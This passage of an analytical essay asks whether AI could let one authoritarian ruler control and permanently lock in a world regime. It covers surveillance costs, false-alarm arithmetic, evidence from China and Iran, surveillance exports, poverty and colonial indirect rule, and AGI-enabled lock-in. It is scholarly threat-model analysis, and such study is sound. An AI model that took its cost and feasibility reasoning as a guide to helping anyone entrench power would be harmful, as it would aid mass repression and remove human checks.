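| Officers to act on the results | One per 300 people, at $10,000 each | $273 billion |

On these assumptions, the total would fall by only 1% if the analysis were free. Bostrom's estimate of $140 per person for his high-tech panopticon comes to about $1.15 trillion a year, about 260 times the cost of analysing the speech. Robots might eventually be cheaper than officers. Buying 27 million robots at $20,000 each would cost about $109 billion a year before repairs if they lasted five years.

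The total in the table is less than 0.4% of world output, so money would not be the main obstacle. The regime would also have to install the equipment and station the officers or robots everywhere, including in countries whose officials did not want to help.

### False alarms

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI will always be poor at predicting which ordinary citizens will become a threat. Active dissidents are rare, so a system that searches the whole population for them flags mostly innocent people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a threat, and the system correctly classifies 99% of threats and 99% of everyone else. Applied to the whole world, it would find about 812,000 of the 820,000 threats, but would also flag 82 million innocent people. Only about one in a hundred of those flagged would be a threat. If the system produced this many alerts every day and each took ten minutes to check,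 checking them would require about 1.7 million full-time officers.

A government can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, but the system then misses more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and think it makes policy swing between harshness and retreat. In China, local officials enforced strict covid controls for almost three years. In November 2022 people protested in many cities, some holding blank sheets of paper. On December 7 the government abruptly relaxed the controls, though it later detained some protesters.

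They go too far in saying that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, and a second check reduces the number if its errors are independent of the first check's. The next table assumes that each check is 99% accurate and that the regime acts only against people whom every check flags.

| Independent checks | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged |
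|---|---|---|
| 1 | 812,000 | 82 million |
| 2 | 804,000 | 820,000 |
| 3 | 796,000 | 8,200 |

In practice the checks would not be independent, because they would draw on many of the same conversations and records. Someone who liked to joke about bombs might fail all three. If a person told nobody about his plans and bought nothing unusual, even excellent AI would have little evidence to work with.

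A ruler may not care much about false alarms, because mass detention of innocent people frightens everyone else, even though it also creates grievances. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect and want to confirm who he is. That is enough to help a regime track the members of a known opposition group, which may be more useful to it than finding future rebels among people with no record.

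### Whether surveillance has reduced protest

The best evidence that AI helps an authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy*, in which Beraja and colleagues combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. About 28,000 of the contracts were between security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit between a province and a county) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, local police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

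It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so places with more AI could have more protests even if the AI prevented some. The researchers solved this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control. Conditions such as thunder and poor visibility affect whether people protest in a particular place on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured protest increased unrest less where the police had already bought more AI. One extra standard deviation of AI cut the weather's effect by a quarter, and AI combined with cameras cut it by about half. Neither cameras without AI nor AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools reduced unrest. A year after buying AI, police forces hired fewer people, with a larger share of recruits in desk jobs.

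A reduction in unrest of this size would be useful to a government, but it is far from total control. The effect is only weakly statistically significant in two of the four versions of the main calculation, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. Their data end in 2020, before language models could read messages well, so the police may be able to do more now. China's ruling party also had a large police force and officials in every district before it bought any AI. A world ruler would lack both in most countries, and the study does not measure how well the same software would work without them.

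*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) stresses how much China's system relies on neighbourhood committees, local party officials and community police stations. It also reports that the China Dissent Monitor, a project that tracks protests, has recorded a continuing rise in public dissent even as surveillance has grown. People still protest about unpaid wages, seized land and pollution because surveillance does not remove their reasons for doing so. The rise in dissent does not contradict *AI-tocracy*, since there might have been even more protests without AI. Many of these disputes are also local, and a government can survive many strikes over wages.

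Iran's government faced a much larger revolt in January 2026, when millions of people took to the streets across all 31 provinces. After the protests that began in 2022, it had installed AI-driven cameras to detect women who did not cover their hair, but many women continued to disobey, and the cameras did not prevent the uprising. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. It still had enough armed men who were willing to shoot. To survive a worldwide revolt, a world regime would need such men on every continent, or machines that could replace them.

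### The digital dictator's dilemma

Frightened people hide what they think, so a ruler who represses them more may learn less about them. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls the AI version of this problem the "digital dictator's dilemma", in a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). AI learns to recognise dissent from examples, and people produce fewer examples when the punishment is severe. Yang found that AI censorship became less accurate as repression increased. Accuracy fell most during crises, when governments most need accurate censorship.

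Mistakes may also reinforce themselves. If software wrongly labels a district as hostile, the police may patrol it more and record more offences there, which seem to confirm the label. In a democracy, journalists, courts or voters might expose the error. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023), a commentary on Yang's work, argues that autocracies have fewer ways to correct these feedback loops.

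Censors could train their AI on posts from X or Facebook, where people write more freely. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that this is of limited help because people in freer countries express political dissent differently. Chinese users also keep inventing new puns, euphemisms and words that sound like forbidden ones. Still, Yang found that data from the free world improves censorship, and Yang's *The Authoritarian Data Problem* describes data from democracies as valuable to repressive AI in autocracies.

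A world regime would have no free countries to take such data from, so its AI might be worse at recognising dissent than China's is now. The regime could keep an archive of what people wrote before it came to power, but slang and grievances would change. Newer language models reduce this problem, because a model trained on decades of uncensored writing may work out a new euphemism from context without many labelled examples, though it still can't detect opinions that people keep to themselves.

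Officials also distort what a ruler knows. Local officials are tempted to hide protests if the central government judges them by how few occur, and to exaggerate threats if it rewards vigilance. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that a ruler may trust a manipulated number more readily when it comes from a computer. AI could help a ruler check officials' reports against satellite images or payment records, but the officials who run the system can also misuse it for their own purposes, as they reportedly did in Henan.

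Surveillance may get much of its power from people's belief that the government sees everything. Those who believe it censor themselves, which takes no effort by the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff". A ruler who relies on it cannot easily tell obedience from support, and may face a sudden revolt if many people at once see the system fail.

### AI in the hands of opponents

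Opponents can use AI too. It can translate leaflets, explain how to encrypt messages and help a few volunteers do work that once took a large organisation. Opponents can run an open-weight model on their own computers without any company's permission. Earlier technology often helped protesters. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies that found the spread of social media supported protest movements and populist parties.

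Anastasopoulos and Lian nevertheless think regimes have the advantage, mainly because they have more resources. Activists who use a commercial model have to send their data to a company's servers, and the company can raise its prices or cut them off. Many widely available open-weight models come from companies in authoritarian countries, and activists may find it hard to check them for hidden restrictions. Simpler countermeasures have had some success. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers to interfere with cameras in 2019, but the authorities suppressed the movement the following year with a new security law and many arrests.

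Opponents of a world regime would probably be in a weaker position, because a regime that controlled the supply of advanced chips could keep the best models for its own officials and leave everyone else with older ones.

### Surveillance exports

China sells surveillance technology to many other governments. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,636 surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, above all in years of domestic unrest. Other signs of democratic decline also tended to appear in those years. China's exports of other advanced technology showed no such pattern, and American surveillance exports did not lean towards autocracies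 or weak democracies.

These sales mostly strengthen the governments that buy. A ruler who buys cameras to prevent a revolt still commands the police who act on what the cameras show. He can also use the system to look for foreign agents, which makes his country harder for an outside power to control. If many authoritarian rulers did this, bringing their states under one power might become harder.

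No country has a monopoly on these tools. China's deals made up about 15% of the total. In the sample used for the main analysis, autocracies and weak democracies made an average of 8.5 deals each. About two of these were with Chinese companies and fewer than one was with American companies, so most were with companies from other countries. These figures count only publicly reported deals and don't measure how large the systems were or how well the buyers used them.

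Carrozza and colleagues think the exports matter most in countries that are still becoming authoritarian. China took decades to build its system, but other governments can now buy important parts of it ready-made. Myanmar's junta has an obvious use for them, and the governments of Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia are also interested.

A supplier of surveillance equipment might still gain some power over its customers. Weber writes in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that China gathers data at home and abroad for social control. If a manufacturer built secret access into its cameras, its government could spy on foreign politicians, blackmail them or find exiles who had criticised it. That government would still need the local police to arrest an ordinary citizen, and a customer who discovered the spying could switch to a supplier in another country.

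Surveillance equipment could become more useful to a single ruler if one country had already become dominant by other means. Carrozza and colleagues point out that a facial-recognition network is hard to remove once a government has connected it to national identity records, and that it may outlast the government that bought it. A conqueror could then take over cameras and databases that dozens of governments had installed to protect themselves.

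## What uneven living standards do to the claim

Most of the cameras and databases that a conqueror could take over are in places with electricity, fast networks and officials who keep records. Hundreds of millions of people live in places without these things. Some people think this would make the world harder to control, because a ruler cannot easily watch or command people who have no phone, no papers and no police station nearby. Others think it would make control easier, because poor countries depend on rich ones for technology and can do little to resist them.

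### How large the gaps are

The IMF forecasts that output per person in 2026 will be about $95,000 in the United States and about $15,500 worldwide. In July 2025 the World Bank counted a country as low-income if its national income was $1,135 per person or less. At market exchange rates, Singapore produces roughly 200 times as much per person as Afghanistan.

The World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people lived in extreme poverty in 2024, on less than $3.00 a day adjusted for price differences. It projects that extremely poor people will make up 9.8% of the world's population in 2026. Sub-Saharan Africa now has 72.3% of the world's extremely poor people, up from 13.9% in 1990, according to Vedomosti's *Нищета в мире в цифрах и графиках* (2026). In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique, South Sudan, Burundi and Zambia, more than 70% of the population is extremely poor. The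 World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts average consumption at about $22 a day worldwide and $1.95 among the extremely poor. The difference has almost doubled since 1990, from about $11 a day to $20.

Access to electricity follows the same pattern. The World Bank's *Accelerating universal energy access* (2026) counts 655 million people without it, more than 560 million of them in Sub-Saharan Africa. SEforALL's *Universal Energy Access* calculates that Africa has connected 453 million people since 2010, but its population grew by 443 million, so the number without power fell only from 591 million to 581 million.

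The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The table combines these estimates with the World Bank's figures for renewable power.

| Measure | World | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet | 76% | 93% | 32% |
| People aged ten and over who own a mobile phone | 84% | over 95% | 57% |
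| People within reach of a 5G network | 59% | 86% | 4% |
| Renewable generating capacity per person | 544 watts | 1,224 watts | 34 watts |

AI use also rises with income. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap between individual countries can be larger. Anthropic's figures for 2025 show that use of its model, Claude, per working-age person was more than 20 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

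Computing power is the most unevenly distributed of all. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Epoch AI estimated the same year that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

In some places the national government is not in charge. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025) estimates that armed groups fully control areas with 74 million people and contest areas with another 130 million. It counts 383 such groups in more than 60 countries. The total of 204 million people is about 2.5% of the world's population and 30 million more than in 2021.

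### Why poverty might limit control

A government can listen only to people who have a device nearby. Most people who are offline, however, live within range of a mobile network. ITU estimates that 97% of people worldwide can get at least a 3G signal, which leaves about 250 million out of range. Another 1.7 billion could connect but don't, because they lack a phone, money, skills or interest. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income.

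A regime could hand out two billion phones at $50 each for $100 billion. Slow networks could carry the recordings of their owners' speech. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day talks for a little under two hours, and a month of that speech, compressed to 8 kilobits a second, would take up about 190 megabytes. The average mobile subscription in low-income countries already uses 3.4 gigabytes a month. It would be harder to make people charge the phones and carry them everywhere. A farmer with something to hide could leave his at home, and the regime would need someone in the village to notice.

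The regime would also need to know who everyone was. UNICEF reported in 2024 that the births of about half of the young children in Sub-Saharan Africa had not been registered. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used "legibility" for what a government gains when it gives people fixed surnames, maps their fields and lists them in registers. European states took centuries to do this, often against resistance from people who correctly suspected that taxes and conscription would follow.

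Such work requires state capacity, a government's ability to collect information, raise taxes and enforce rules in its territory. Jeffrey Herbst's *States and Power in Africa* (2000) explains why many African governments have had little of it outside their main cities. For most of the continent's history, land was plentiful and people were scarce. A family that disliked its ruler could move away, and a ruler gained little by paying for roads and officials in thinly populated country. In Europe, a king who neglected a border province might lose it to a neighbour. African states that became independent around 1960 could survive without governing the countryside. They faced much less danger of losing it, because they agreed to keep the colonial borders and foreign governments recognised whoever held the capital.

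Herbst's argument is about what rulers had reason to pay for, so it does not show that a much richer ruler would fail to control outlying provinces. Africa's population has also grown more than tenfold since 1900, which spreads the cost of a road or a police station over more people. But a world ruler would have even less reason than an African president to worry about a neglected province, since no neighbouring state could take it.

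Bostrom's high-tech panopticon would cost $140 per person a year. That is about 0.15% of output per person in the United States, but a fifth of the roughly $700 worth of goods an extremely poor person consumes in a year, so a poor government could never pay for it from local taxes. A world ruler could easily afford it, since watching all of the roughly 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $114 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. But he would get almost no revenue in return, so he would do it only if he feared these people or cared about controlling them for its own sake.

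### The cost of ruling very different people as one state

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore give a more general reason why one state might not cover the world. Their paper *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) and book *The Size of Nations* (2003) describe a trade-off. A large state spreads the fixed costs of government, such as a foreign service, an army and a tax office, over more taxpayers, but it also has to apply one set of policies to people who want different things. The further a policy is from what someone wants, the less they benefit from it.

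Their model places everyone along a line according to where they live and what they want. Suppose that each government has a fixed cost k, and that a person loses an amount h for each unit of distance between himself and his government. A dictator wants as much revenue as possible, but must keep a share δ of his people content enough not to overthrow him. If rulers draw borders to maximise their combined revenue, the number of states is

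N = √(δh / 2k)

When δ is one half, N is also the number of states that gives people the greatest total benefit. If h is 1,600 times k (a ratio chosen only for illustration), the formula gives these results:

| Share of people whom the ruler must keep content | Number of states |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 |

Greater differences between people, measured by h, lead to more states. The number of states, N, doubles when h becomes four times as large. This supports the view that an uneven world is harder to unite, but AI could weaken that effect. A ruler with robot soldiers and automated officials might need to satisfy hardly anyone, and the table shows that there are fewer states when δ, the share of people a ruler must satisfy, is smaller.

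AI might also change the other two terms. If it let a government fit its services to each person's language and customs, h would fall and larger states would be more practical. If it made government cheap to run, k would fall, and small states would lose less by being small. The model leaves out war, so it can show which borders would be most profitable to rulers but not whether anyone could conquer the territory inside them.

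Income differences are a further obstacle to a world state, mainly if it is democratic. Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland showed in *The Breakup of Nations* (1997) that a region may secede because it wants more or less redistribution than the rest of the country. In a democratic world state, most voters would be far poorer than the average American. If they divided world output equally, each person would get about $15,500, and Americans would lose about five sixths of what they now produce. Rich countries are therefore very unlikely to join a world state in which everyone has an equal vote.

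Rich countries might join a world state that gave poor people no vote, or they might rule poor countries from outside. Large gaps in living standards therefore make a world state less likely to form by agreement, but more likely to be authoritarian if one forms at all. The coalition of mostly rich democracies that MacAskill and Hadshar propose is an example.

### Why poverty might make domination easier

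Poor countries are easier to defeat in battle. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost fewer than 50 men. A state with superintelligence might have an even greater advantage over most countries, few of which have nuclear weapons to deter it.

An outside power would rarely need to fight a poor country, because its government would be cheap to buy. A country of 20 million people that produces $700 per person and collects 15% of that in taxes has a budget of $2.1 billion a year. The United States could match that budget with less than 0.01% of its output. The government would be reluctant to lose such a subsidy, and the outside power could pay a rival politician if the president became difficult.

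Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024), in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, argue that AI would make poor countries even more dependent on richer ones, both economically and politically. Poor countries already have little bargaining power. If AI and robots did the factory and office work that rich countries now send abroad, poor countries would lose export income while their need for foreign technology grew. The paper also warns that AI could make repressive governments in these countries more durable. A foreign power could then control such a country by controlling only its president, who would use the imported AI to control everyone else.

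Suppliers have shown that they can cut customers off. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it, although India had not adopted the sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. In January 2025 the American government published a rule that would have exempted a small group of close allies from limits on advanced AI chips and capped the number that most other countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before its main requirements took effect, but a later government could bring it back.

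The strength of such a threat depends on how much the customer uses the service and how long replacing it would take. If foreign AI supported a fifth of a country's output and took two years to replace, losing it would cost the equivalent of 40% of one year's output. If it supported 2% and took six months to replace, the cost would be 1%. Most poor countries today are close to the second case. The threat works better against a middle-income country whose banks, hospitals and ministries rely on AI than against a poor country, where villages without electricity have no cloud services to lose.

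Governments that buy AI from abroad can also switch suppliers. They can use open-weight models too, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a government already has on its own machines. But the government still needs chips to run it, and most countries have few. China and the United States compete for customers, which gives small countries some room to bargain. They would lose that room if either country came to dominate the other, so a country could more easily use AI dependence to extend supremacy it already had than to gain it.

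### The colonial empires as a test

European states came closer to ruling the world than any other group of states has, and they did it while the gap in wealth and weapons between Europe and most other places was growing. Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) puts the share of the globe that Europeans had brought under their control by 1914 at 84%. The figure is that high only if it includes independent countries that European settlers had founded, such as the United States and Brazil. Even the British Empire, the largest, covered only about a quarter of the world's land and people.

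Hoffman's explanation for the conquests also helps explain why no single empire won. European rulers fought one another almost constantly for centuries, spent heavily on war, and copied whatever worked. He compares this to a tournament in which each contestant must keep improving. This competition made European guns, ships and fortresses far better than those of most other continents. It also kept the leading European states close in military strength, because France, for example, could not gain a lasting advantage over Britain with a weapon that British workshops could copy.

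The European powers therefore divided Africa among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming the African coast, and in 1898 Britain and France came close to war at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan, before France withdrew. Both governments judged that the territory was not worth a war. If the American and Chinese AI industries remain within months of each other, the two countries could similarly divide influence over many weak countries, with no single ruler over them all. The analogy fails if an intelligence explosion gives one state as great an advantage over its rivals as Europeans had at Omdurman.

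Control inside each empire was often thinly staffed. The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene found that Britain governed Nigeria in the late 1930s with fewer than 400 administrators for some 20 million people, or about one for every 54,000. The Indian Civil Service had around 1,000 officers for about 300 million people. Most of the soldiers and clerks were local. London expected colonies to fund themselves, and poor subjects paid too little tax to cover many European salaries.

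Britain's answer was indirect rule, which meant controlling a territory through local rulers and posting few British officials there. In northern Nigeria, emirs went on collecting taxes and judging disputes, supervised by a British resident. In India, more than 500 princes still ruled about two fifths of the territory, though Britain controlled their foreign relations. Officials knew little about what happened in most villages and often did not try to find out, so long as the taxes arrived and nobody rebelled.

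Thin rule could still be brutal. Agents of King Leopold II of Belgium forced people in the Congo to collect rubber by holding hostages and burning villages, and German troops killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908. Rule through local men was not necessarily freer. Mahmood Mamdani argues in *Citizen and Subject* (1996) that colonial governments turned many African chiefs into small despots. Villagers had previously been able to restrain or abandon a bad chief, but they could not do so once European troops backed him. He might also be their judge, tax collector and employer of forced labour. An empire can therefore meet the authoritarian condition among people who have never seen one of its officials.

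Ethiopia and Japan escaped conquest by getting modern weapons themselves. Ethiopia bought rifles and artillery and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Japan rebuilt its army, industry and government on Western models and became an empire itself. Both already had functioning central governments, which most of the poorest countries would need today to make good use of open-weight models.

AI would change the conditions that limited the reach of colonial rule. A ruler with enough chips could assign an AI administrator to every village, or every person, and none of them would fall ill, need a pension or sympathise with the people they governed. But an AI administrator in a data centre can only give instructions, and people or machines in the village would still have to carry them out.

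### Whether AI will widen the gaps

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) expects that AI could widen the gap in living standards between countries. Its December 2025 report on Asia and the Pacific, *The Next Great Divergence*, is named after the gap that the Industrial Revolution opened between countries. It says that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth, but countries with good power supplies, computing, skills and administration would gain the most. Without deliberate policy, AI might then reverse several decades in which incomes in poorer countries had been catching up.

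*The Global Impact of AI* (2025), an IMF working paper, models the world economy and similarly finds that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Rich countries have more office jobs in which AI is useful, are better prepared to adopt it, and have better access to chips and data. The paper finds that better preparation and access would help poor countries but probably not close the gap.

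Evidence on adoption is more mixed. The World Bank economists Yan Liu and He Wang found in 2024 that middle-income countries accounted for more than half of the world's visits to generative AI websites, which is more than their share of world economic output. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%. Because a basic version is free, people with a phone and an internet connection have been quick to take up AI whatever their country's income, but people without them have hardly started using it.

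Devices and networks can also spread quickly. Abungu and colleagues note that internet access in Myanmar rose from less than 1% of the population in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. Poverty can fall almost as fast. East Asia's share of the world's extremely poor people fell from 53% in 1990 to 4.8% in 2026, according to Vedomosti. China in particular grew by using cheap labour to make goods for export. Abungu and colleagues fear that automation will prevent countries that have not yet grown this way from doing so.

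Those countries are also becoming harder to help. The World Bank's 2026 report on poverty, as summarised in Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), finds that more than half of extremely poor people live in nine economies. The Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of extremely poor people will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by fragility and conflict, or in both.

Even if poor countries were catching up rapidly, large income gaps would remain for a long time. If a country with one fiftieth of American income per person grew by 5% a year while the United States grew by 3%, it would need about 200 years to catch up. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a few decades should therefore expect it to arrive in a very unequal world, whether or not the gaps are narrowing.

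It is unclear whether narrower or wider gaps in living standards would make world control more likely. If the gaps narrowed, more people would have phones, bank accounts and registered identities, so a ruler could watch them more easily, but their governments would be richer and better able to resist. If the gaps widened, the poorest places would stay hard to watch, but watching them would cost a smaller share of the ruler's wealth. If one country outgrew the others as Davidson describes and its output rose a hundredfold, it could pay for surveillance of everyone in extreme poverty with less than 0.01% of its income.

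### Satellites, drones and robots

A very rich ruler might not wait for poor countries to build roads, power lines and police stations. Commercial satellites already photograph nearly all of the earth's land every day, in enough detail to show a new road or a burnt village but not a person. Satellite internet works where there are no cables or phone masts, and the operator can turn it off remotely. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals on its Starlink network near suspected fraud centres in Myanmar, in areas where the national government had little power. But the network had also given the fraudsters a connection that no government supplied, and rebels in several countries have used it too.

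Drones can watch people more closely, but each one covers a small area. Suppose that one drone can follow everything that moves within 50 square kilometres. The Democratic Republic of Congo covers about 2.3 million square kilometres, so watching all of it would require about 47,000 drones in the air at all times, and perhaps three times as many in total to allow for charging and repairs. The ruler would need far fewer to watch only roads and settlements. Much of the country is forest, though, and cameras cannot see through the trees.

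Armies using drones in poor countries have found it easier to capture towns than to govern the country around them. Mali's army, with Turkish drones and Russian mercenaries, retook the northern town of Kidal from rebels in November 2023, but two years later jihadists were blocking fuel deliveries to the capital. Myanmar's army had aircraft, drones, Chinese surveillance equipment and control of the national phone network, but the BBC estimated in December 2024 that the army fully controlled only about a fifth of the country.

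These armies had few drones compared with what a future superpower would have, and their soldiers were unreliable. Robots could replace the soldiers. About 447 million people in rural Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, according to the World Bank. At one robot for every 300 people, a ruler would need about 1.5 million robots, which would cost $30 billion at a guessed price of $20,000 each. Each could charge from a few solar panels, so the lack of a power grid would not stop them. No company yet sells a robot that can patrol a village and arrest people, but if such robots existed in large numbers, money would again be a minor obstacle.

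Repairs would be a larger problem. Dust and rain would damage machines that were days from the nearest workshop, and people who disliked the machines would soon learn to sabotage them, for example by pushing them into rivers. The machines would also need to understand what they saw and heard. Africa has around 2,000 languages, many with little written text on which to train a model, and an outsider cannot tell from the air who owns a field or who runs a village. AI could learn by talking to people, but only if they were willing to tell it the truth.

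A ruler might find it easier to pay whoever was already in charge. *Navigating Violence*, a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) based on research in Cameroon, Iraq and the Philippines, describes people in contested areas who obey armed groups' rules, hide family members or keep their children home from school. Many of these places have several competing authorities. Outside organisations can deal with such groups without governing the area. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) describes how the ICRC reviews its relationships with them each year so that it can reach people under their control. A world ruler could offer the same commanders money and weapons in exchange for obedience on a few matters, as colonial governments did with chiefs, but his reach would then extend only as far as the commanders allowed.

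### Unequal living standards under one ruler

One government can rule both rich and poor people, so inequality does not prevent the world from coming under a single system, though people sometimes argue that it does. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in Britain in 1913 was about seven times that in India, which Britain ruled. In South Africa under apartheid, the average income of white people was more than ten times that of black people, who lived under the same government and had no vote in it. Both governments helped keep these gaps large. Countries with similar incomes can also have separate governments, as Denmark and Sweden do.

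Whether one power could defeat, buy or outgrow both Norway and Burundi therefore depends on its advantage over its strongest rivals, none of which is among the poorest countries, and not on the gap in living standards between the two. The gap does affect how many people a ruler could reach. A ruler who controlled everything that happened online would reach about three quarters of the world's people today. To reach the rest, he would have to build far more infrastructure or accept indirect rule.

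How closely a world ruler would control poor regions depends on what he wanted. If he wanted only to prevent anyone from building a rival AI, he could ignore most of them, because they lack the necessary chips and electricity. If he wanted to control what people believed and whom they met, he would have to put devices, machines or loyal agents in every village, which would cost more than the villagers paid in taxes. The threat of biological weapons might force him to do this even if he didn't care what the villagers thought. A small laboratory needs much less power and equipment than a data centre, so he would have a reason to search the places that past empires left alone.

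## Whether such a regime could last

A regime would have to keep searching every village for hidden laboratories permanently, but according to 80,000 Hours, no oppressive regime has stayed in power in unchanging form for more than about a century. It attributes their collapse to foreign enemies, resistance at home and the deaths of leaders. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) add a fourth cause, changes in values that follow from new technology, and argue that a regime with AGI could guard against all four.

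### How past regimes ended

Foreign armies have ended some of the worst regimes. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital in about two weeks. Outsiders can also change a state without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns during its long isolation, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Other regimes fell to their own people. Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania for 24 years with the help of a secret police. In December 1989 protests spread to the capital, the army changed sides, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish revolts like this one, which succeed because the regime's essential supporters join in or stand aside, from revolts that defeat a regime whose supporters stay loyal. If obedient AI replaced the soldiers and police, only the second kind would be possible, and the rebels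 would have to overpower the regime's machines.

A leader's death is a problem for such a regime because the successor may want different things. After Joseph Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let most Chinese people return to fairly normal lives and began introducing markets. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, he suggests that revolutions bring bloodthirsty true believers to power, and that prospects stay bleak until that whole generation has died.

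Studies of dictators in general find that death in office seldom brings down a regime. The political scientists Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases the regime was still intact a year later, compared with 43% after coups, civil wars and other exits, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Frantz explains that such dictators tend to leave behind officials who are keen to carry on as before. This is compatible with Caplan's argument, because a regime can survive its leader's death and still become less brutal. A year after Stalin died, the Communist Party still ruled the Soviet Union, but the regime was already becoming less murderous.

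Ageing would matter much more to a world ruler who had made coups and invasions impossible than it does to most dictators. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in other ways first. The world ruler would have few other ways to lose it.

The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, after many party members had lost faith in communism. Caplan attributes this to the example of countries where people were obviously richer and happier. In extracts from his chapter published by Econlib (2005), he describes a dilemma. A totalitarian regime needs future leaders who believe in it, so it should shield them from foreign ideas. But if it has freer rivals, it has to learn from them to keep up, and this exposes its future leaders to the ideas most likely to demoralise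 them. The historian Stephen Kotkin describes a similar difficulty on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Peter the Great needed a modern navy to compete with other powers, which required industry and trained officers, but he wanted to keep Russia's old hierarchy.

A world regime would not face this dilemma, because no rival would punish it for falling behind. This is one reason Caplan fears world government. He thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession.

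Some communist regimes survived alongside freer countries. Dimitrov's *Why Communism Did Not Collapse* counts ten that fell between 1989 and 1991 and five that did not: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba. The book attributes their survival largely to changes in their institutions. A regime can therefore last by giving up some of its original aims. China's, for example, is much less totalitarian than it was under Mao.

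When an authoritarian regime falls, another often replaces it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, and found that about half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another. A world government could likewise pass from one dictator to the next. One reader of Caplan's extracts offered ancient Egypt as an example of how long a system can last with little outside pressure. Egypt had kings from some 30 dynasties over about 3,000 years, so kingship lasted far longer than any ruling family.

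### What lock-in means

According to Finnveden and colleagues, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilisations.

Suppose this observer gives each of ten possible world orders a 10% chance of prevailing in the long run. The next year, a general seizes power everywhere, and the observer gives his order a 95% chance. The coup has locked in the world order, even though the general could still change his mind and hold elections. The philosopher Toby Ord instead speaks of lock-in when key aspects of the future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because how hard a change is depends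 on who might make it, and the general could easily change the order but doesn't want to.

They acknowledge a weakness in their definition of lock-in, which does not distinguish a dictator who made his first thoughts permanent from a society unlikely to change its mind because it had already reflected for a very long time. Lock-in also need not be tyrannical. Human extinction would be a lock-in event, and people could lock in a democracy that only its voters' decisions could change.

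Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it technologically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume its builders can align AI with those values, which they argue is possible with enough time and effort. They also assume the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, though gaining that dominance is the hardest part of many routes to world rule. They barely discuss whether anyone would want to build such an institution, and do not claim that anyone is likely to.

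### A constitution that AI enforces

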